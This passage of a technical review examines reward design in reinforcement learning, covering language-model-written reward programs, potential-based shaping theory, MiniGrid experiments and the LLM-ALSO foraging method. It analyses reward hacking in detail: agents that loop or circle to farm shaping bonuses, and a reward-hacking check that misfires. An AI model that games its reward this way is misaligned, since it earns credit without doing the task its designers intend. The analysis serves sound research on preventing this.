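Wang and colleagues then varied what the model saw when it revised a program. When they removed both the warnings and the standing list of mistakes, leaving only the numerical results and a request for something better, success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they restored the list but not the warnings, success recovered to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining differences from the full method were too uncertain to show that the warnings helped, and a single failed run accounted for much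 of the shortfall on DoorKey.

If general advice provides most of the benefit, the model could be given that advice from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models. They compared pairs of training runs that used the same standing advice and the same training seed. In each pair, one agent trained on the model's first program and the other on a revised version of it.

| Language model | Puzzle | First program | After revision |
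|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Revision raised the average in five of the six rows, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the greater chance of a lucky result across six comparisons. Even in the clearest case, Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six tied. Ten seeds are too few to rule out a real benefit, but it is much less certain than the headline figures suggest.

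The headline KeyCorridor result looks particularly fragile. Haiku's revised programs averaged 86.7% in the main experiment but 46.5% in this one, and two smaller reruns of the standard method gave 71% and 55%.

Wang and colleagues also compared diagnosis with a small search in the style of Eureka. Using the same number of model calls and training episodes as diagnosis, Haiku wrote two programs, revised the better one twice without warnings, and kept the best result. This search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis. The differences were again too uncertain to show whether diagnosing a bad program or choosing among several works better.

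### False alarms

The reward-hacking rule sometimes flagged programs that were working. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and did not fall on DoorKey. These averages come from only three seeds each, but the false alarms can plausibly be explained. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, can earn about 0.5 from legitimate one-time bonuses, which puts it right at the rule's threshold for reward hacking.

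The rule failed completely on simulated running and hopping. These tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the average reward was around 2,000, and the script reported reward hacking in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. On the hopping task, the resulting agents had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents that kept the environment's normal reward and trained for the same total number of episodes.

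Replacing the rule with one that checked for falling or stagnant returns stopped these false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents. Such a rule is useful only if it compares the reward with a sound measure of the task.

### Testing a reward at the right time

Short trials can also make a reward that will eventually work well look poor, because the agent is still incompetent. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) addresses this by comparing a few finished reward programs at several points during training. Each time, it copies the partly trained agent, including its policy and the state of its learning algorithm, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and ranks the results by a common task metric. Starting from identical copies prevents an agent's earlier luck from influencing the comparison.

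On a task where a robot arm must open a cabinet, the early rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward for basic progress. Later, a reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. RHYVE can then switch from the dense reward to the later one. If the rankings never settle, it doesn't switch.

The first test used a prepared set of rewards. Agents that trained only on the task-like reward had a final success score of 0.022, and those that began with a short warm-up on the dense reward reached 0.163. Doubling the length of the warm-up lowered the score to 0.089. With two sets of rewards written by language models, the short warm-up raised the peak score from 0.145 to 0.207 in one and from 0.211 to 0.639 in the other. The best schedule varied between sets, and the results differed widely between seeds.

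These findings suggest that relying on a single early trial can mean rejecting a good reward or approving one that later stops being useful. RHYVE reduces that risk but requires more training, because every comparison needs a separate copy of the agent for each reward. Like Eureka, it also needs a sound task metric and at least one good candidate reward.

### What a component family would have prevented

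A designer that can set only weights writes no code, so it cannot confuse action numbers or request nonexistent information. A component family would therefore prevent the misreadings that Wang and colleagues found, provided the components are correct. Whoever writes the components could still make the same mistake, and every reward that uses the faulty component would have the same error, but a person needs to check the list only once. Better documentation also helps, even without this restriction. When Wang and colleagues described the interface fully in the prompt, none of the programs they evaluated used an invalid action or a nonexistent field.

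Whether flooding can occur depends on which components are on the list. If one component is "moved forward on this step", a weight of 0.02 recreates the circling agent. Limiting the size of the weights would do little, because 0.02 is already small and the damage comes from how often the agent receives the reward. A reviewer would need to know each component's largest possible total over an episode as well as its weight. If the list contained only one-time events, such as first picking up the key, no choice of weights could reward endless circling.

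Restricting rewards to a family of components doesn't prevent shaping that is too weak. The designer can give a useful component a tiny weight, or put most of the weight on a component that rarely changes. Requiring the weights to add up to one prevents the designer from making all of them tiny, but the largest weights can still go to the wrong components.

The final DoorKey program would fit in a component family because, apart from the task reward, it needs only terms for the first key, the opened door and standing still too long. On that puzzle, free-form code seems to have offered little that a good short list of components could not. KeyCorridor is a harder case. The revised programs did much better than the human-written reward in the main experiment, and a list based on the human-written reward might have left out whatever made the difference. Wang and colleagues did not test a model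 that could choose only weights, so their results show failures that a restriction could prevent, but not how well the restricted model would do.

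## A distance bonus in a grid world, with and without the potential form

A fixed list of components limits which quantities a reward can use, but the formula applied to each quantity also matters. Distance to the goal is about as easy to interpret as a component can be. One formula for rewarding an agent that gets closer leaves the best policy unchanged, but with another, no agent learned to solve a puzzle that agents could solve without the bonus.

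### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem while training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. On each lap it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

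Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A move right followed by a move left now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than the goal is worth.

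The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every move to the left. The same pair of moves then earns −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. This is equivalent to giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewarding the agent for the change in potential.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping reward of the potential form, γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), leaves exactly the same policies optimal as the task reward alone. This holds whether the potential Φ is a good guide to the task, a useless one or a misleading one.

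### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Write Φ₀ for the potential of the state where an episode starts, Φ₁ for the potential after one step, and so on up to Φₙ, where the episode ends. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁).

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ₁ − Φ₀ + γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁ + γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂ + … + γⁿΦₙ − γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ₋₁.

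The γΦ₁ from the first step cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, the γ²Φ₂ from the second cancels the −γ²Φ₂ from the third, and so on. Only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀.

The agent cannot influence Φ₀, because it does not choose where it starts. If the other term is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

The grid robot from the first section, with `closeness` as its potential and γ = 0.9, shows the cancellation. Its step from 0.5 to 0.625 earns 0.9 × 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.0625. The step back earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.175, which discounting reduces to −0.1575. The total is −0.095, and the formula gives the same total from the start and end states alone, 0.9² × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.095. A bonus that gave 0.125 for the step forward and nothing for the step back would give the robot a total of 0.125 for the same round trip.

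### The conditions

In a task that never ends, the term γⁿΦₙ disappears if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove the term by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which nonzero potentials in terminal states change the agent's best choice. The agent can end the episode in one of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward by ending in the state that gives no reward. Leaving the shaping reward off the last step does not help, because the same imbalance can arise one step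 earlier. Grześ also requires zero potential when an episode reaches a time limit, because the state it stops in still depends on the agent's actions.

The theorem also assumes that the potential depends only on the state and does not change during training, although later work relaxed the second requirement. A sum of potentials is also a potential, so the guarantee still holds when the potential combines several components with fixed weights.

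Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from adding a bonus with the potential form and multiplying the reward by a positive number, no change to the reward is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma points out that broader kinds of shaping can be safe under extra assumptions, but a designer who uses a bonus without the potential form has to show that it is safe in the environment at hand.

Finally, a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the task reward, but that reward may itself be a poor proxy for what the designer wants. If OpenAI's researchers had added such a bonus to the score in the boat race, circling the lagoon would have kept the same advantage over finishing the race.

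### The same distance in two formulas

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (November 2026), Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the formula matters on two MiniGrid tasks. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava with one opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of the grid.

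They trained PPO agents with four main kinds of reward:

- **No shaping.** The agent receives only the usual MiniGrid reward for reaching the goal, here with a limit of 324 steps.
- **Straight-line potential.** Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. It rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal.
- **Shortest-path potential.** Φ has the same form but uses the length of the shortest route around walls and lava.
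- **Progress-only bonus.** The agent receives the increase in the straight-line potential whenever it gets closer to the goal, and nothing when it moves away.

The progress-only bonus and the straight-line potential use the same distance, so comparing them isolates the effect of the form. The study consisted of 160 runs of 3 million steps each, with ten seeds per condition. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests of each experiment before running it, and label the analyses they added later as exploratory.

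The progress-only bonus has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, and a short calculation shows how large it is. The starting distance is √72, or about 8.5 squares, so moving one square closer earns at most 1 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.118. An agent can go back and forth between two squares by stepping forward, turning twice, stepping forward again and turning twice. This cycle takes six actions and earns the bonus once. With γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth

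0.118 + 0.118γ⁶ + 0.118γ¹² + … = 0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

Going back and forth earns a total of about 1.9, even if the agent has to stop after 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns a task reward of 0.94, or about 0.78 after discounting. On a direct route it also collects slightly less than 1 in progress bonuses. Its return is therefore below 1.8, slightly less than it would get by going back and forth.

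With the straight-line potential, the same six actions earn at most about 0.06 in total. If the agent repeats them forever, shaping adds no more to its return than it would under any other policy.

### None of 20 runs learned

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten agents on each task with the progress-only bonus and the 7×7 view, and none of the 20 learned to reach the goal. The table gives the average success rate on new maps at the end of training.

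| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 100% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 76% | 61% | 93% | 0% |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 96% | 93% | 68% | not tested |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 71% | 71% | 89% | not tested |

The SimpleCrossing result is the most striking, because agents solved that task without any shaping but failed when trained with the bonus.

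The agents ended up looping in almost every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 points in bonuses before discounting, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the straight-line potential. The two-square cycle in the calculation earns only about 6.4 points in 324 steps, so the agents must have found loops that earn more.

The agents that learned nothing also died less often than any other group on LavaCrossing. During the first 500,000 training steps, 7.7% of their episodes ended in lava, against 22.5% for agents trained without shaping, so deaths alone would have made them look the safest.

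A readable name is not enough to show that a component is safe, because "progress towards the goal" could describe either the safe formula or the exploitable one. If the list had included the progress-only version, a designer who could set only weights could not have subtracted reward for moving away, and a larger weight would have made looping more attractive compared with the task. Someone has to check the formula inside each component, and in particular whether an agent can gain net reward by returning to where it started.

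### What the potential form did not fix

The straight-line potential was safe in the theorem's sense, but it brought no clear benefit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's main measure was the area under the curve of success over time, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an agent learns early and keeps succeeding. On LavaCrossing with the 7×7 view, it was 0.56 without shaping, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.84 with the shortest-path potential. With the 5×5 view, the figures were 0.44, 0.45 and 0.79. On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential measurably slowed learning compared with no shaping.

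The straight line to the goal often runs through the lava, whereas the shortest path always runs through the opening. Agents without shaping mostly failed on LavaCrossing because they never found the opening, and 88% of their timed-out episodes ended on the near side of the lava. With the 7×7 view, agents with the straight-line potential timed out on the near side in 23% of all episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019), by Trott and colleagues, reported that simple distance rewards often leave agents stuck in such dead ends. The grid experiments that Ng and colleagues ran in 1999 had no walls, so the distance they used was also the length of the shortest path.

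Part of the benefit in this comparison may still come from extra information, because computing the shortest path requires the complete map, which the agent never sees. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not separate this part from the rest.

Both potentials also led to more deaths early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps, the share of episodes that ended in lava was as follows.

| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
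|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5×5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

A likely cause is the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, which the theorem needs in order to hold. The potential is negative everywhere except at the goal and in the lava, where the episode also ends. Halfway to the goal it is −0.5, so an agent that steps into the lava from there receives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a complete episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, and only success earns the task reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal still receives the 0.5 for stepping into the lava.

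Lowering the potential next to the lava did not help. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar subtracted 0.118 from the straight-line potential on those squares, 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava. A lower potential beside the lava makes approaching it less attractive, but it also increases the reward for the final step in, from 0.5 to about 0.62 in the example. A designer with a list of approved components might well include a penalty for being near danger and expect it to reduce accidents, but in the potential form that penalty cannot penalise the fatal step.

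The third problem is still unexplained. On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, all ten runs without shaping learned, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never did. In those three runs, episodes that timed out collected more total undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). A negative potential produces a small positive reward for standing still, because γΦ − Φ is positive when Φ is below zero. Over 324 steps far from the goal, these rewards can add up to about 3 points.

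To test whether this was the cause, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except where the episode ends, which turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The narrow view may make the shaped return hard to predict, or the training software's automatic rescaling of rewards may distort the signal.

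### An unchanged optimum and a changed learner

The theorem compares the total returns of complete policies. A learning algorithm starts with an initial policy and improves it using individual rewards, and the theorem does not limit how long that takes or what the agent does while learning.

Wiewiora proved an equivalence in 2003 that makes the gap easier to see. In simple forms of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a table estimating the return from each action in each state. Bahrpeyma explains that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on such an agent as leaving the reward alone and adding the potential to its initial estimates. A potential is in effect a first guess about which states are good. With enough experience the agent will correct a bad guess, but it may first spend a long time exploring the wrong places.

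Shaping can fail even when the potential is a perfect guess of each state's value. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the highest return obtainable from each state as the potential. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of 0 and every other move a negative one, so the agent only has to find the moves that earn 0. On an empty 25×25 grid, an agent whose value estimates started at 0 learned the route quickly, but when the estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

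If the agent's action values start at 1, untried actions look better than tried ones, so it keeps trying everything. The first action it tries can look better than all the untried ones if the values start at −1, and the agent may then keep repeating a bad move.

Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential can correct for a bad starting value, but the potential has to stay at zero where an episode ends, so the whole constant reappears as a reward or penalty on the last step. This can push the agent towards every ending or away from all of them, including the goal. The effect may help explain why half of the agents in the shifted runs on SimpleCrossing were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes after 500,000 steps.

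A potential can also penalise a step in the right direction. Suppose the grid robot's route were 80 moves long instead of 8, so that each move raised `closeness` by 0.0125. A correct step from a `closeness` of 0.5 would earn 0.9 × 0.5125 − 0.5, or about −0.04. Staying put would earn −0.05, so the correct step is still better, but an agent whose estimates start at 0 would rate it below any action it has not tried. Scaling up the potential also increases the penalty.

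The strength of the shaping matters for a similar reason. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) shapes the reward for a chip-design task using a potential that is a weighted combination of two terms. It reduces the shaping as training goes on because shaping that is too strong can outweigh the task reward and slow learning.

### A language model's score as the potential

If any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, nobody has to understand the potential or trust its source. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba build on this idea in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026). In their design, a language model breaks a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key. At each step, the model takes a short description of the situation and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant.

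This restricts the form of the reward but not its content. The score has no readable formula, and it may be wrong in any state. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked the claim on a task with three states in a row. Moving forward from the second state to the third gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move forward twice, for a return of 0.9. They compared all four possible policies under four potentials, including a deliberately misleading one with values up to 20 times the size of the task reward. Moving forward twice was the best policy under all four potentials.

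But the check did not follow the rule that the potential must be zero where an episode ends. For a potential of 1 in every state, it gives a best return of 0.71. With a potential of zero at the end, the best return should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Since 0.71 equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.9² × 1, the final state must have kept its potential of 1.

The four chosen potentials still gave the right answer, but the proposition allows any bounded potential, and some would give the wrong answer. Suppose the final state has a potential of −2. If we leave out Φ₀, which is the same for every policy, moving forward twice now has a return of 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72. Moving forward once, going back and repeating this forever has a return of about −0.47, so it becomes the better policy. The language model's scores are never negative, so this exact failure could not occur in the system, but a task with several possible endings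 could still reproduce Grześ's example.

### When the subgoal changes

A more serious problem arises when the agent completes a subgoal. The printed shaping reward is

F = γΦ(next state, current subgoal) − Φ(state, current subgoal),

with the same subgoal in both terms. While the subgoal stays the same, the terms cancel from one step to the next as before. When it changes, the last step under the old subgoal adds a potential that the model computed for the old subgoal, and the next step subtracts one that it computed for the new subgoal. If the change comes after t steps, the amount left over is

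γᵗ × [Φ(state, old subgoal) − Φ(state, new subgoal)].

The model will usually give a high score to a subgoal the agent has just completed and a low score to one it has just started. The leftover amount is then a bonus for completing subgoals, and the agent can influence how many it completes and when. The published proof omits this term, treating the sum as if it cancelled completely.

Suppose the goal is worth 1 point, γ is 0.99 and the potential runs from 0 to 1. An agent that goes straight to the goal in 20 steps has a return of about 0.83. Another agent detours to complete an unnecessary subgoal after ten steps and reaches the goal in 30. If the old score is 1 and the new one is 0 at the switch, the second agent gets 0.90 for the subgoal and 0.75 for the goal, for a total of 1.65, which makes the detour the better policy.

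Unnecessary subgoals were common when Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5:14b, a 2024 model, to plan 20 MiniGrid tasks. Its plans averaged eight subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the reference plans, and 5.3 of the eight matched nothing in the reference. In this design, the agent also gets a new plan at regular intervals or when it fails to complete a subgoal in time, so a long episode can give it more subgoals to collect.

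The formula is easy to repair. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko for potentials that change during training. It requires the designer to use the potential in force when the agent leaves a state for the subtracted term, and the potential in force when it arrives for the added term. Here that means

F = γΦ(next state, new subgoal) − Φ(state, old subgoal).

The sum cancels again if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The software also has to store each score and reuse it on the next step, because a language model may score the same situation differently the second time.

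The repaired reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it gives the agent a large penalty each time it makes real progress by completing a subgoal. If the score was 0.9 just before completion and the next subgoal starts at 0, completing the subgoal earns −0.9. Klassen shows the potential used in the 1999 experiments for a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. That potential depends on how many flags the agent has collected, so it rises with each one instead of restarting from zero.

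No training results show how this works in practice. Hounwanou and colleagues trained agents on the 6×6 version of DoorKey with three seeds and only 30,000 steps per run. They switched the shaping off because calling the language model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Agents with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and ordinary PPO agents in 28.1%, but results varied too much between runs to establish a difference. The agents with subgoals never moved past the first one, because the completion checker looks for phrases such as "unlock the door", while the model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again". Without shaping or a change of subgoal, the leftover term could not have shown up in these runs.

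## Level-Based Foraging: a language model limited to six components

Wu and colleagues combined the potential form with a fixed list of readable components in LLM-ALSO (May 2026), which trains teams of agents to forage for food. LLM-ALSO usually trained better teams than the alternatives Wu and colleagues tried, but they did not compare it with free-form reward code or measure how often reward hacking occurred.

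### The foraging game

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a square grid looking for food. Every agent and food item has a level. On each step, an agent can stay still, move in one of four directions or try to load food. Agents next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*). For example, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent can collect a level-3 item only if both try to load it on the same step.

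The agents receive a reward only when they collect food. The rewards for all the food on the board add up to 1, and each item's share depends on its level. On a board with a level-3 item and a level-1 item, the first is worth 0.75 to the team and the second 0.25. The game's public code, *lb foraging*, limits each episode to 50 steps.

This reward is sparse. An agent gets nothing for trying to load a heavy item alone, or for waiting beside it for a teammate who never arrives.

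Wu and colleagues used five versions of the game, on boards from 8×8 to 15×15 squares, with two or three agents and one to four items of food. In one version, the agents could see only two squares in each direction. They trained the teams with two standard algorithms:

- **QMIX** estimates how valuable each agent's actions are and combines the estimates into a value for the whole team. It learns from a store of past episodes called a replay buffer.
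- **MAPPO** is a version of PPO for teams. It learns only from recent episodes.

### Six components, a strength and a mode

The potential in LLM-ALSO is a weighted sum of six components:

| Component | What it should encourage |
|---|---|
| Collection progress | Getting closer to collecting food successfully |
| Approach | Moving towards food that the team is able to collect |
| Coverage and discovery | Exploring the board and finding food |
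| Joint-collection readiness | Meeting the conditions for loading an item together |
| Target allocation | Spreading the agents sensibly over the available food |
| Late-stage stability | Less erratic or back-and-forth movement late in training |

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and a separate number, β, multiplies the whole shaping reward.

The language model also chooses a mode, such as "early discovery", "collection readiness" or "late stability". The mode guides the choice of weights towards what the team needs at that stage, but adds nothing to the reward. An early-discovery proposal, for example, puts most of the weight on coverage and approach.

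Wu and colleagues describe each component's purpose but give no formulas. Readers can therefore see what a set of weights is meant to encourage, but they cannot check whether "approach" measures distance in a straight line or along a walkable route, or how "stability" is calculated from movement.

Two language models choose the weights. The Critic reads the task results and a summary of the team's behaviour, including how much of the board the agents covered, how often they failed to load an item and whether they crowded around the same food. It writes a diagnosis that lists likely problems, the evidence for each and the risks of changing course. The Generator reads the diagnosis and proposes several new sets of weights. Some target the diagnosed problem, some try a different direction, and some stay close to the current weights. Neither model controls the agents, and the Generator cannot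 add a seventh component.

### One step towards the food, and back

A small example shows what these rewards look like. Suppose the weights are 0.5 on approach, 0.3 on coverage and 0.2 on readiness, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. For illustration, let each component run from 0 to 1. The agents are halfway to the nearest food (approach 0.5), have seen 40% of the board (coverage 0.4), and are not yet in position to load anything (readiness 0). The potential is

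Φ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.37.

One agent now steps towards the food, which raises approach to 0.6 and the potential to 0.42. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.42 − 0.37 = 0.0458. If the agent steps back, the reward is 0.99 × 0.37 − 0.42 = −0.0537. With the second step discounted, the team loses about 0.007 over the round trip. Setting β to 0.5 would halve all these amounts.

That small loss comes from the potential form. If the designer had used the same weighted sum directly as a reward, the team would have received 0.42 for the step out and 0.37 for the step back. Going back and forth for all 50 steps would then have earned about 15.6 after discounting, while collecting all the food earns at most 1.

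### The validation gate

LLM-ALSO tests proposed weights in two phases.

The first phase chooses the initial weights. The Critic examines a training run without shaping, and the Generator proposes three weight settings. After a trial run of each, the models review the results and propose three more. LLM-ALSO then selects one setting and continues training the partly trained team from its trial.

In the second phase, LLM-ALSO runs its short trial branches at two fixed checkpoints. Each branch starts from the current team, and one keeps the old reward weights as a control. If a branch with proposed weights wins, the main run continues with that branch's weights and trained team.

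A formula chooses the winner. It uses only the original task reward, so a branch gets no credit for earning shaping rewards. The score is

S = 0.35L + 0.35A + 0.20F + 0.10B − 0.10(B − L) − 0.10V,

where L is the average return over the last few evaluations, A measures the return over the whole branch, F is the final return, B is the best return and V is the spread of the last few returns. The term B − L is a penalty for branches that peak briefly and then fall back.

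The formula is simpler than it looks. The penalty subtracts 0.10B, which exactly cancels the 0.10B that the formula adds for the best return. What remains is

S = 0.45L + 0.35A + 0.20F − 0.10V,

so a brief peak affects the score only through the averages and the spread.

Wu and colleagues print the scores from one run, with QMIX on the 10×10 board. The numbers in brackets are margins over the control.

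| Branch | After 1 million steps | After 1.5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights (control) | 0.216 | 0.765 |
| First round, proposal 1 | 0.275 (+0.058) | 0.627 (−0.138) |
| First round, proposal 2 | 0.383 (+0.167) | 0.756 (−0.009) |
| First round, proposal 3 | 0.254 (+0.038) | 0.767 (+0.002) |
| Second round, proposal 1 | not listed | 0.686 (−0.079) |
| Second round, proposal 2 | not listed | 0.573 (−0.192) |
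| Second round, proposal 3 | not listed | 0.570 (−0.195) |

At the first checkpoint, LLM-ALSO adopted the proposal with a margin of 0.167. At the second, it kept the old weights because the margin of 0.002 was too close to a tie.

At the second decision, all six proposals stayed within the component family, but five scored below the control, and the six averaged about 0.10 worse than it. The three second-round proposals, which the models wrote after seeing the first results, all scored well below the control. The restriction still allowed the Generator to propose harmful weights, so LLM-ALSO depended on the gate's testing to avoid using them.

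The first decision is harder to interpret. The team was learning quickly at that point, and the control's score rose from 0.216 at the first checkpoint to 0.765 at the second, roughly 0.11 per 100,000 steps. At that rate, a margin of 0.167 corresponds to a lead of about 150,000 steps. With only one score for each proposal, the table can't show whether that lead came from the new weights or from a lucky early discovery.

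### Past events in the potential

Wu and colleagues do not assume that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. Their potential also depends on a cache, which records, for example, which regions the agents have visited, which attempts to load food recently failed and which agent is heading for which item.

The cache can give a round trip a positive net reward. In the example above, suppose the agent's step towards the food also reveals a new part of the board, raising coverage from 0.40 to 0.45. When the agent steps back, approach returns to 0.5 but coverage stays at 0.45. The potential is now 0.385 instead of 0.37, so the agent gains about 0.007 from the round trip instead of losing that amount.

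However, the agent cannot repeat the trick, because it can discover that part of the board only once. If we count the cache as part of the state, the agent has not returned to its starting state, and the shaping rewards still cancel from one step to the next. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the potential form to potentials that depend on any set of variables, provided that the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The cache therefore need not change the best policy, as long as each potential keeps its value until the next step subtracts it. The formula Wu and colleagues print has this property.

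The cache could still slow learning. It is used only to calculate the potential, so if the agents cannot observe it, the same move from the same position may earn different rewards for reasons they cannot detect.

For teams, the guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. Earlier proofs for several agents showed that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But a game can have good and bad equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping can affect how well the final team performs.

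### What happens when the episode ends

A potential that is nonzero at the end of an episode is a more serious threat because it can change the best policy, as in Grześ's example. In foraging, it could reward a team for not collecting food.

Suppose three agents are standing around the last of four equally valuable items, ready to load it. Late in training, the weights might be 0.4 on approach, 0.4 on readiness and 0.2 on collection progress. Approach and readiness are both 1 and progress is 0.75, so the potential is 0.95. Once the agents collect the item, progress rises to 1, but approach and readiness drop to 0 because no items remain, so the potential falls to 0.2.

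The table compares collecting the item on step 20 with waiting beside it until the episode ends on step 50. It uses β = 1 and γ = 0.99 and leaves out amounts that are the same in both cases.

| Behaviour | Potential set to zero at the end | Potential left as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the item on step 20 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Wait beside it until step 50 | 0 | 0.57 |

With the potential set to zero, the team gets more reward by collecting the food. Without that rule, it gets more by surrounding the food and leaving it there. This is reward hacking, even though the reward function uses only approved components, non-negative weights and a potential. This analysis assumes that the learning algorithm treats the time limit as the true end of the episode and that the components work as described here.

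Wu and colleagues do not specify the potential at the end of an episode. Their formula is safe if the accompanying code sets the final potential to zero. Otherwise, the danger depends on β, for which they give no upper limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the final potential is zero and the task rewards only reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. A team that nearly succeeded then gets no more in total than one that wandered aimlessly, so some designers may deliberately use a nonzero final potential, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

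### Changing the weights during training

LLM-ALSO can change the weights twice in a run. If each change happens between episodes, the weights stay constant within every episode, so the shaping rewards still cancel. But the team learned its value estimates under the old potential, so after a change they start out wrong by the difference between the old and new potentials.

QMIX adds another complication because its replay buffer stores rewards calculated with the old weights. The buffer in LLM-ALSO holds 5,000 entries. If these are whole episodes of up to 50 steps, as is usual for QMIX, it can take 250,000 steps to replace them all, and a validation branch lasts only 300,000. Wu and colleagues do not mention emptying the buffer or recalculating the stored rewards. If the branches inherit the buffer, a branch testing new weights can spend most of its trial training partly on rewards from the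 old ones, while the control does not have this problem. MAPPO avoids it because it does not reuse old episodes.

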